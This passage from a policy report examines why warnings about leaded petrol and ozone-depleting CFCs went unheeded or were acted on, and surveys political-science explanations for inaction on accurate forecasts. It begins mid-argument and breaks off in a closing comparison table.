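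The first claim was already in dispute in 1925. Kehoe had found lead in men from Columbus, Ohio, who had no known exposure, and took this as normal. Howard Haggard of Yale replied that only contamination could explain it. Aub had examined bones from 26 amputations and found stored lead in only seven, mostly from patients who turned out to have had some exposure. Kehoe's own experiment should have made him cautious, because his untreated guinea pigs contained as much lead as the treated ones. Dust from returned cans of the additive had blown into their pens. If everyone in a population is contaminated, comparing two groups within it cannot show what life without lead would be like.

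The second claim was roughly true but did not show that lead was harmless. Suppose a person absorbs *a* micrograms of lead each day and excretes a fraction *k* of the lead stored in the body. The stored amount stops growing when it reaches *a*/*k* micrograms, because excretion then equals absorption. If *k* is 0.0002, someone who absorbs 20 micrograms a day ends up with 100 milligrams in the body, and someone who absorbs 40 ends up with 200. Both then excrete as much as they absorb, but the second person has twice as much lead in the bones and blood.

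The threshold was based on symptoms that doctors could see, such as colic, anaemia and paralysis. Kehoe had no good evidence about subtler effects, and his sponsors had little reason to pay for research into them. Industry-funded research did sometimes produce inconvenient results. According to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*, a Harvard study that lead manufacturers funded from 1920 found that lead accumulates in the body. The greater problem was that the same interests paid for most of the research and for the scientists who interpreted it to the public. A similar concern arises when AI developers measure their own systems.

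### Patterson's natural levels and Needleman's teeth

The main challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had measured the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites. Lead from the air and from equipment kept contaminating his samples, so he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory.

In a 1965 paper Patterson estimated how much lead people would absorb from rock, soil, water and food without industry. He concluded that the body of a typical American held about 200 milligrams of lead, compared with a natural level of about 2, and that average blood lead was about 25 micrograms per 100 millilitres, compared with a natural level of about 0.25. The people Kehoe considered "normal" were therefore carrying about a hundred times the natural amount, and their blood lead was already almost a third of his threshold. Patterson and his colleagues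 later found that lead in Greenland's ice had risen more than two hundredfold since about 800 BC, most steeply after 1940.

This invalidated Kehoe's baseline, but it did not prove that 25 micrograms did any harm. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatrician, looked for harm in children without symptoms. Blood shows mainly recent exposure, so he collected shed milk teeth, which store lead over years. His 1979 study drew on more than 2,000 first- and second-grade pupils in two towns near Boston. He compared 58 children with high levels of lead in their teeth with 100 who had low levels. After he adjusted for differences such as the parents' intelligence and education, the high-lead group scored about 4.5 points lower on an IQ test. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, also rated children as more distractible and disorganised the more lead their teeth contained.

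A family doctor could not notice a loss of 4.5 IQ points in one child, but the loss matters across a population. If IQ has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone's score fell by 4.5 points, that share would almost double, to about 4.5%.

Critics, some working with the lead industry, attacked Needleman's selection of children and his statistics, and accused him of misconduct in the early 1990s. Investigators found errors but no misconduct, and later studies supported his findings. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children from seven studies that had followed them from infancy. IQ fell most steeply at levels far below Kehoe's threshold, dropping 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre and only 3 more as it rose from 10 to 30.

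### The American phase-down

By the early 1970s American cars were emitting 200,000 tons of lead a year, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, four times Aub's estimate. The first big change came mainly from limits on other exhaust gases rather than concern about lead poisoning. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in those gases, and carmakers planned to achieve them with catalytic converters, which pass the exhaust over a thin layer of platinum and similar metals. Lead coats the metal and stops it working, so General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed petrol without lead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large filling stations to offer it from July 1974, and most new cars had converters from the 1975 model year.

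The EPA also issued a rule in December 1973 to cut the lead in all petrol, on health grounds. Ethyl sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the rule by five votes to four, holding that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm. The decision rejected the standard of proof Howard had asked for in 1925.

Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, closely tracking the fall in petrol lead. This evidence helped persuade the Reagan administration, which had considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol, to tighten them. The EPA estimated in 1985 that a 90% cut in the lead allowed in leaded petrol would cost about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits roughly ten times as large. By about 1990 average blood lead had fallen to 2.8, partly because of other measures, such as ending the use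 of lead solder in food cans. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

Other countries took longer, and Algeria was the last to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, mainly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. For people born in the late 1960s, the estimated loss was 5.9 points per person. The estimate is rough because nobody measured blood lead nationally before 1976, so they inferred earlier levels from the amount of lead in petrol. It also leaves out heart disease and other damage to adults.

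### What people could have known in 1925

Henderson, Hamilton and Aub identified lead as the hazard and understood how it would reach people and that it would build up in the body. Henderson also predicted how the public would fail to notice the harm. They did not know what dose was harmful, and expected recognisable lead poisoning, mainly among adults in garages and heavy traffic. Nobody could yet have predicted that children who seemed healthy would lose a few IQ points.

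The warning was therefore weaker than the one about orbital debris, and the 1926 committee had some reason to hesitate. The best forecast then available would probably have changed little, because the members had already read Henderson's. They would almost certainly have given different advice if they had seen Needleman's results, which did not yet exist.

But the ignorance should not have lasted until 1979. Chemists could measure lead in bone by the 1920s, and psychologists already had IQ tests. In 1943 Randolph Byers and Elizabeth Lord followed up 20 children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning and found that 19 were doing badly at school or had behavioural problems. Independent scientists with a steady budget could have studied children with lower exposure decades before Needleman did.

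If the companies had expected to pay for the whole loss, they would have had a strong reason to fund that research and to develop other additives. The failure was therefore mainly one of incentives, which let a real gap in foresight in 1925 last for half a century. A lack of technical alternatives explains little, because refiners eventually replaced lead with more intensive refining, alcohol and compounds in the same family as benzol. Kettering had discussed two of these three options in 1925. The replacements were not harmless either, since benzene, the main ingredient of benzol, causes leukaemia.

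## The ozone layer: a harm no one foresaw for forty years, then a warning that was heeded

Thomas Midgley, who found the lead additive for General Motors, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people in their homes. CFC-12, which Midgley's team made in 1928, is neither flammable nor poisonous. In 1930 he demonstrated this to the American Chemical Society by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. DuPont and General Motors sold it as Freon, and manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, aerosol cans and plastic foam, and as solvents for cleaning electronics.

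People judged CFCs safe because the chemicals did no harm to anyone nearby. CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, so they are harmless to breathe, but they also last for decades and spread around the world. The British scientist James Lovelock detected CFC-11 in the air over remote parts of the Atlantic in the early 1970s. In a 1973 paper, he described it as "no conceivable hazard".

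In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published the first warning in *Nature*. They calculated that CFCs would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years and that the only important way for them to leave it was by rising into the stratosphere. There the CFCs would release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and damage to crops.

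### How CFCs destroy ozone

The process Molina and Rowland described has four steps:

1. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air, so over several years winds carry them into the stratosphere.
2. Above about 20 kilometres, strong ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom (Cl) from the molecule.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

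Steps 3 and 4 then repeat. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

At any moment, however, most of the chlorine is in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. Early models therefore predicted a slow loss of ozone, greatest at an altitude of around 40 kilometres.

Over Antarctica, however, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air in winter, and the air becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. The two harmless compounds react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits this gas. The chlorine then destroys ozone through a faster cycle, which does not need the free oxygen atoms of step 4. Within weeks almost all the ozone between about 14 and 20 kilometres is gone. The models of the 1970s left out reactions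 on cloud surfaces.

### The first limits, 1974 to 1985

The chemical industry called the theory unproven and asked for time to test it. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making the compounds if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Like Kehoe's promise about leaded petrol, DuPont's did not specify what evidence would count.

The public reacted faster, and many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays. In 1975 the company that made Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its products. In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in nearly all aerosols, which had accounted for about half of American CFC use. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. These steps were cheap because hydrocarbon gases and simple pumps could do the same job. The European Community, whose producers exported a great deal, only capped its CFC production capacity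 and cut aerosol use by 30%.

The scientific case then seemed to weaken. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 7% of the world's ozone would eventually disappear if emissions continued at the same rate. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and between 2% and 4% in 1984. The Reagan administration shelved a plan for wider limits, and DuPont had already stopped most of its research on substitutes. Meanwhile, CFC use in refrigeration, foam and solvents was growing fast enough to cancel out the reduction from aerosols.

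In March 1985 twenty countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and to further talks but did not limit any chemical.

### The Antarctic hole and the Montreal Protocol

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s, from around 300 Dobson units to below 200. A hundred Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure, so the layer had shrunk from about three millimetres to less than two. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

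The 1974 warning was right about the cause and direction of the change but wrong about its size and location. The loss was many times larger than anyone had forecast, and it occurred at the opposite end of the Earth from most of the emissions.

Nobody could yet prove that CFCs had caused the hole. Some scientists blamed the solar cycle, and others thought ozone-poor air was rising from below. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because its cause was uncertain, and relied on the models of gradual worldwide ozone loss. Public alarm about the hole probably still put pressure on the delegates.

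On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. Two weeks later, NASA reported that research flights from southern Chile into the ozone hole had found sharp drops in ozone wherever chlorine monoxide rose. Governments had therefore agreed to a 50% cut before they had the strongest evidence for it.

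### Why countries agreed

The simplest explanation is that limits were cheap compared with the harm, even for a country acting alone. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, compared the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto climate treaty in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), using official American estimates for ozone (in 1985 dollars) and economists' estimates for climate (in 1990 dollars).

| Policy | Benefit to the United States (billion dollars) | Cost to the United States (billion dollars) | Net benefit (billion dollars) |
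|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Same limits, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | −313 |

Under the cost-loss rule, the United States should have limited CFCs on its own if it thought the science had more than about a 1.5% chance of being right (21 divided by 1,373). Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the estimate depends heavily on how one values future lives. But even a benefit one-fiftieth as large would have exceeded the cost. The Environmental Protection Agency published these figures in 1988, after the Montreal Protocol was signed, though the president's economic advisers had reached a similar conclusion in 1987.

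This explains American support better than European support. British and French producers did not want to lose exports, and their governments resisted deep cuts. Congress was considering bills to restrict imports from countries that did not limit CFCs, which made refusal more expensive for them.

DuPont's change of position also helped. In 1986 it supported international limits and said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation made them worth selling. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that the company saw a chance to replace a cheap product with more profitable ones. Stricter American rules were also a real possibility, and DuPont preferred limits that bound its foreign competitors too. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it could afford to give them up.

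Profit does not explain when DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators, who had reminded him of the company's 1975 promise, that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later an international panel reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole and that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March the company announced that it would stop production.

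Trade restrictions gave countries that might have preferred to stay out of the Protocol a reason to join. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs, and eventually many products containing them, from non-members. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country saves 3 units by staying out but loses 10 units through reduced trade if every other country has joined. If members account for a share *m* of the world market, the country loses 10*m*, so it should join once *m* exceeds 30%. The Protocol could take effect only after countries responsible for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. In this example, any country still outside at that point would lose about 6.7 units to save 3.

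China and India had large domestic markets and less to fear from such restrictions, so they held out for help with the cost of switching. In 1990 the members set up a Multilateral Fund with up to $240 million for its first three years, part of it conditional on the two countries joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. Every country has now ratified the Protocol.

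| What helped on ozone | Where it was missing |
|---|---|
| Acting alone was worthwhile for a leading country | In 1946 a country that disarmed alone would have been exposed. Most satellite operators own too few satellites to gain from disposal alone. |
| The main producer could sell the replacement | Anyone could make the alcohol that competed with Ethyl's lead additive. Data brokers have no substitute product. |
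| Countries lost trade by staying out | No comparable penalty applies to launching countries with lax debris rules. Safe Harbor spared American firms the EU's limits on data transfers. |
| Those asked to give something up received payment | Nevada got no offer it would accept for Yucca Mountain. |
| Members reviewed the limits on a schedule | Nobody carried on the independent study of leaded petrol that the 1926 committee had urged. |

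The ozone problem was also unusually manageable because a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and few voters cared which gas their refrigerators used.

### Scheduled review

The 1987 limits were too weak to protect the ozone layer. In the mid-1980s, by rough figures, the atmosphere held about 9 million tonnes of CFC-12. A molecule lasts about a century, so the air lost about 90,000 tonnes a year, while people released about 450,000. If emissions had been halved to 225,000 tonnes, the amount in the air would still have grown by 135,000 tonnes a year. To stop the increase, countries had to cut emissions by about 80%.

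The negotiators did not have to settle this in 1987, because the Protocol requires members to reassess the limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. If members cannot agree on a change, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poor members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The change then binds every member without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

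At the first review, in London in 1990, members agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. Two years later in Copenhagen they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996, with poorer countries following by 2010. In 2016 the Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

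Regular review made it easier to act while the science was unsettled. A government that doubted the forecasts could accept a modest cut because it would see new evidence before being asked to cut further. Companies could see the direction of policy and began to invest in substitutes. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit to the technical panels, where industry engineers found they could replace CFCs faster than expected. But a review does little good unless someone has the power to act on it.

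### Recovery and new leaks

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish a joint scientific assessment every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept their current policies, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The executive summary of the 2026 assessment is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Press reports on the latest measurements, including The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), now put the recovery of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s.

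The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, and its greatest shortfall of ozone was more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010 (WMO (2026)). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, averaging 25 million square kilometres at its peak. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and quotes a NASA scientist who estimates that the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000. To separate the effect of the treaty from the weather, *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) looked in the satellite record for the pattern of change across seasons and altitudes that falling chlorine should produce, and found it.

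Some countries have not kept their promises. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported from atmospheric measurements that annual emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, although members had reported almost no production since 2010. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace around half of the increase or more to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to their earlier level.

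Measured emissions of HFC-23, a strong greenhouse gas, also exceed what countries report. In November 2026, members asked for more analysis but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

The treaty also has a legal gap, because it exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that more escapes, and that at current trends these emissions could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) adds space debris to the causes of delay. Satellites release metal particles as they burn up, and these may help chlorine destroy ozone. If so, the five-year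 disposal rule that protects low orbit also harms the ozone layer.

### How better foresight would have changed the response

Between 1930 and 1974 no one foresaw that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and nobody was clearly at fault. The British scientist Sydney Chapman worked out the basic chemistry of ozone only in 1930. No instrument could measure CFCs in ordinary air until Lovelock built one, and scientists did not understand how traces of a gas could destroy far larger amounts of ozone until about 1970. The best forecast available to Midgley would have shown no danger. A rule that made DuPont pay for all later harm would not have helped much, since the company had no reason to expect any.

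After 1974 the forecast was good enough to justify some action, and governments took some. An accurate prediction of the ozone hole would very probably have brought stronger limits sooner. The industry's best argument in the early 1980s was that the expected loss was small and shrinking, which it could not have said of a seasonal loss of a third or more. Events after March 1988 support this. DuPont gave way within days of the new evidence, and two years later the members of the Protocol agreed on a complete phase-out. Better evidence had no such effect on Congress in the cases of nuclear waste and privacy.

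Incentives still explain part of the delay, especially in Europe, where producers had more exports to lose. But these incentives were weak enough for evidence to overcome, so ozone is the clearest case in this report where the main obstacle was a lack of foresight.

The hole began to open around 1980, only about six years after Molina and Rowland's paper warned of the danger, and CFCs already in the air will go on destroying ozone for decades. Countries acted too late to prevent the damage but early enough to keep it from becoming far worse. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world without the treaty, assuming that production grew by 3% a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

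## Why accurate warnings go unanswered

Better evidence led to action on the ozone layer but had much less effect on nuclear waste, privacy and orbital debris. Political scientists, economists and historians have proposed several reasons why officials may not act on an accurate warning. Much of their evidence comes from storms, floods and wars, which happen often enough for researchers to compare many cases.

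### What voters reward

Politicians who want to be re-elected have little reason to prepare for disasters if voters do not reward them for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether voters do, by matching votes in about 3,100 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. The study separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. Its statistical model compared each county with itself at other elections and removed national swings, so a county that always floods or always votes Republican could not distort the result.

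Raising federal disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 a person won the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

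Healy and Malhotra also estimated that an extra 1% of preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar spent. The protection lasts into later cycles, but it wears out by an assumed 6% a year, and the money could have earned 4% a year elsewhere. Together these reduce the value of the savings by about a third per cycle, so each dollar spent saves $5.00 in the next cycle, then $3.39, $2.30 and so on, for a total of about $15. The margin of error on the damage estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $28. The total is also an average, so the next project might save less than earlier ones did.

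Gilens, Mendelberg and Short doubt that voters are indifferent to disaster prevention (*The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, 2024). In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. When respondents rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending, spending on prevention increased support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief. Voters approved nine of eleven state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022, though eleven is too few to show that these measures are unusually popular.

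The two findings are compatible because the survey told people what each governor had done, whereas real voters rarely hear about a strengthened levee. Gilens and colleagues suspect that prevention gets too little publicity and that officials underestimate how much the public wants it. Either way, a politician gains little by paying for prevention. American spending on spent nuclear fuel follows the same pattern, as the government pays damages but does not fund a repository.

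### Who pays and who gains

Olson (2008), in *collective action*, restated his 1965 argument about why large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. If ten identical firms would gain from a policy, a firm that lobbies for it alone gets a tenth of the benefit. In a group of a million, each member gets a millionth, and those who did nothing benefit just as much. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed each have common interests, but most of them belong to no organisation that works for those interests.

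An example from OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics* shows how unequal the incentives to lobby can be. A rule against air pollution would cost ten companies $8 million each and bring 340 million Americans benefits worth $10 each. The benefits would total $3.4 billion and the costs $80 million. But if a lobbying campaign could change the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points, that change would be worth $800,000 to each company and $1 to each American.

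The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the politics of a policy depend on whether its costs and its benefits each fall on a few people or on many. *Models of Regulation*, DeLong's 1982 review of the book, lists the four resulting types of politics.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | Majoritarian | The National Data Center promised everyone better statistics and put everyone's privacy at risk |
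| Few | Few | Interest group | General Motors needed lead-free petrol for its catalytic converters, and Ethyl wanted to go on selling lead |
| Few | Many | Client | Taxpayers compensate utilities for spent fuel the government has not collected |
| Many | Few | Entrepreneurial | A strict federal privacy law would protect the public at the expense of data brokers |

Preventing a technology's harms usually benefits many people a little and burdens a few people heavily. Wilson thought such policies could still pass if a skilled advocate roused the public, often after a scandal. Olson also allowed that a group member with a very large stake may act alone and let the others benefit for free, as SpaceX does when it shares its collision warnings.

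A common objection to Wilson's scheme is that often nobody knows in advance who will gain and who will lose. DeLong takes this objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck. Interests can also change sides, as General Motors did over leaded petrol, so an analysis of the interests involved in 1925 would have been a poor guide to what happened fifty years later.

### Short horizons and invisible success

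Suppose a flood barrier costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage in a town where a severe flood has a 1% chance of happening each year. On average the barrier would save $1 million a year, or $50 million over fifty years, so by the cost-loss rule the town should build it. But a mayor who counts only the four years until the next election would expect it to save $4 million, less than it costs, and would not build it.

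Discounting, which means valuing a future gain or loss less than an equal one today, can lead to the same decision. At 4% a year, the fifty years of savings are worth about $21 million today. At 10% they are worth about $9.9 million, slightly less than the barrier costs.

The mayor who builds the barrier anyway has a 96% chance of leaving office before a severe flood occurs. Even if one does, nobody can see the damage the barrier prevented. Orbital debris poses the same problem, because nobody can point to the collision an operator prevented by bringing down a rocket stage.

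Impatience seems to matter less than this invisibility. Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spending spread over three years, so voters were not simply rewarding the most recent spending. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term won no votes either, so the problem was not just that a successor got the credit. Governments can also plan for the long term when they have reason to, as Finland did with its 1983 timetable for nuclear waste, which lasted through many changes of government.

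### Early ignorance and brief opportunities

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol fits this pattern well. In 1925 it was a new product sold in a few places, but by the 1970s most of the country's cars ran on it. Collingridge advised favouring technologies whose mistakes people can correct cheaply.

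Collingridge's dilemma fits spent fuel and orbital debris less well, because experts described both problems while the industries were still small. Late control can also be quick, as when industrial countries largely stopped making CFCs within nine years of signing the Montreal Protocol. The dilemma therefore explains why early warnings are often vague, but not why governments ignore precise ones.

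To study when governments change policy, the American political scientist John Kingdon carried out 247 interviews in the late 1970s with people involved in federal health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately. A change becomes likely when the three come together in a brief "policy window", which a crisis or an election may open. For example, Congress passed the Privacy Act four months after President Nixon resigned over Watergate, although Ware's committee had reported the year before.

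In January 2005 state experts described the flood danger in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb". Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the next year 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Healy and Malhotra attribute the result to the hurricane, which the measure's supporters cited on the ballot.

The chance to act after a disaster passes quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called flood protection their top concern, though the two questions were not identical. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government began a project to improve the city's defences by 1978. It postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. Most disasters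 do not create a chance to act at all, since damage in a county did not predict more preparedness spending there.

The weakness of Kingdon's account is that a policy window is much easier to identify afterwards than in advance. Governments can also create windows on purpose. The Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews, for example, put its limits back on the agenda without a crisis.

### Minds and organisations

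Bazerman and Watkins divide the causes of inaction into cognitive, organisational and political ones. The political causes are mainly the pressures from organised interests described above.

The cognitive causes are people's tendencies to be too optimistic about their own situation, to put off costs, and to feel worse about harm they cause by acting than about equal harm they allow by doing nothing. The organisational causes arise when several departments each hold part of the information and none has the job of combining it. One example is the AEC's neglect of the salt mine next to its Lyons site.

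Officials also try to avoid the failures they would be blamed for. Wilson found that many agencies worry mainly about avoiding a catastrophe, and that each has its own idea of what counts as one. In DeLong's examples, an official at the Food and Drug Administration fears approving another thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects, more than delaying a drug that might have saved patients. Airline regulators feared the bankruptcy of a large carrier more than high fares. Agencies can therefore be very cautious about dangers that would make the news and careless about others.

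The evidence for Bazerman and Watkins's explanation is mostly case studies of disasters, such as the attacks of September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. This is a serious limitation, because the officials and executives who acted on CFCs had the same biases and also worked in large organisations. Optimism and divided responsibility may slow every response, but they do not explain why people act on some warnings.

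### Signals and noise

The discussion so far assumes that people could recognise a good warning when it arrived. Roberta Wohlstetter questioned this in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in Hawaii in December 1941. She distinguished signals, the clues that point to the real danger, from noise, the much larger number of irrelevant or misleading clues.

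American codebreakers could read Japanese diplomatic messages. In September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report exactly where ships lay in Pearl Harbor, which in hindsight looks like preparation for an attack. But Japan was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, and stronger evidence pointed to Southeast Asia. A warning to American commanders on 27 November named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets, and Japan did attack the Philippines and Malaya within hours of Pearl Harbor. In Hawaii the army commander guarded against sabotage by parking his aircraft close together, which made them easier to bomb.

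Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in a 1978 article, "Analysis, War, and Decision", that some intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous and people interpret it according to what they already expect. If analysts are quicker to sound the alarm, they will raise more false alarms, and officials will stop listening. Israel mobilised in the spring of 1973 against an Egyptian attack that did not come, and mobilised too late when one came in October. *Bridging gaps in research and practice for early warning systems* (2025), a paper on natural hazards, reports that too many warnings can make the public trust them less, and that people who have been through a mild event may underestimate a severe one.

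The best argument that foresight is the main limit on action is that people who look back from a disaster find the warning that came true and overlook the others. Officials at the time faced all the warnings and could not take every precaution. Molina and Rowland's paper on CFCs, for example, followed warnings that fleets of supersonic airliners would destroy ozone, and airlines never bought those fleets. Meyer's finding that people overestimate how many good warnings about conflict there are also supports the argument. Its strength depends partly on how many warnings turn out to be false.

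Noise is a good excuse for inaction in the first years after a warning about a technology, but a poor one thirty years later. A surprise attack happens once, and the enemy hides its plans, whereas spent fuel and orbital debris build up in the open. If noise were the main obstacle, action should follow once the evidence became clear, as it did on CFCs in 1988. Congress had clear evidence of what the missed waste deadline was costing, and it still refused to fund Yucca Mountain. Betts himself thought the decision-makers who received intelligence made the worst mistakes more often than the people who collected or analysed it.

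### Warnings that reach officials without a response

Famine is a useful test case because it develops over months and specialists monitor it closely. Forecasters began warning of a food crisis in Somalia in the second half of 2010. Donors increased their aid sharply only after the United Nations declared a famine in July 2011, and about 260,000 people died.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation finds similar delays in responses to warnings of armed conflict. Officials ask for more data and certainty before they act, and existing emergencies take up their attention and money. Often no rule states who should respond or when, and some places lack the staff or supplies to respond quickly. Three decades of better forecasting have not solved these problems. The Center cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that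 have not yet had a conflict, yet aid budgets are shrinking.

The Center argues for more prevention, so it has reason to present the warnings as good ones. But it also acknowledges that a system may detect that violence is starting without explaining why, which leaves officials unsure what to do.

Humanitarian agencies have tried to avoid the delay by deciding beforehand. Under an approach called anticipatory action, they agree on a forecast threshold, a plan and funding, then act when the forecast crosses the threshold. This is a pre-committed trigger, a promise to take a stated action when a stated threshold is crossed. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that early help can improve food security and protect livelihoods. Anticipatory action works less well in conflict zones and places with poor data.

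A trigger still requires political will, since someone has to set the money aside before the danger is visible. But that will is needed only once, when the cost is still only a possibility and nobody yet knows who will have to pay. The threshold also has to be precise, unlike the one in Kehoe's promise about leaded petrol.

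## Did foresight or the will to act fail more often?

In five of the six past cases, all except ozone, a better forecast would probably not have brought timely action, because those able to act had more to gain by waiting.

| Case | First specific warning | Lead time | What the forecast got right and wrong | What blocked action | Would a better forecast have changed the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
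| Nuclear arms race | 1944, Bohr | 5 years, to the Soviet test | Right about the race; Groves put the Soviet bomb about 16 years too late | Neither side would disarm first, and nobody had a safe way to inspect | Probably not. Mainly incentives, then missing means |
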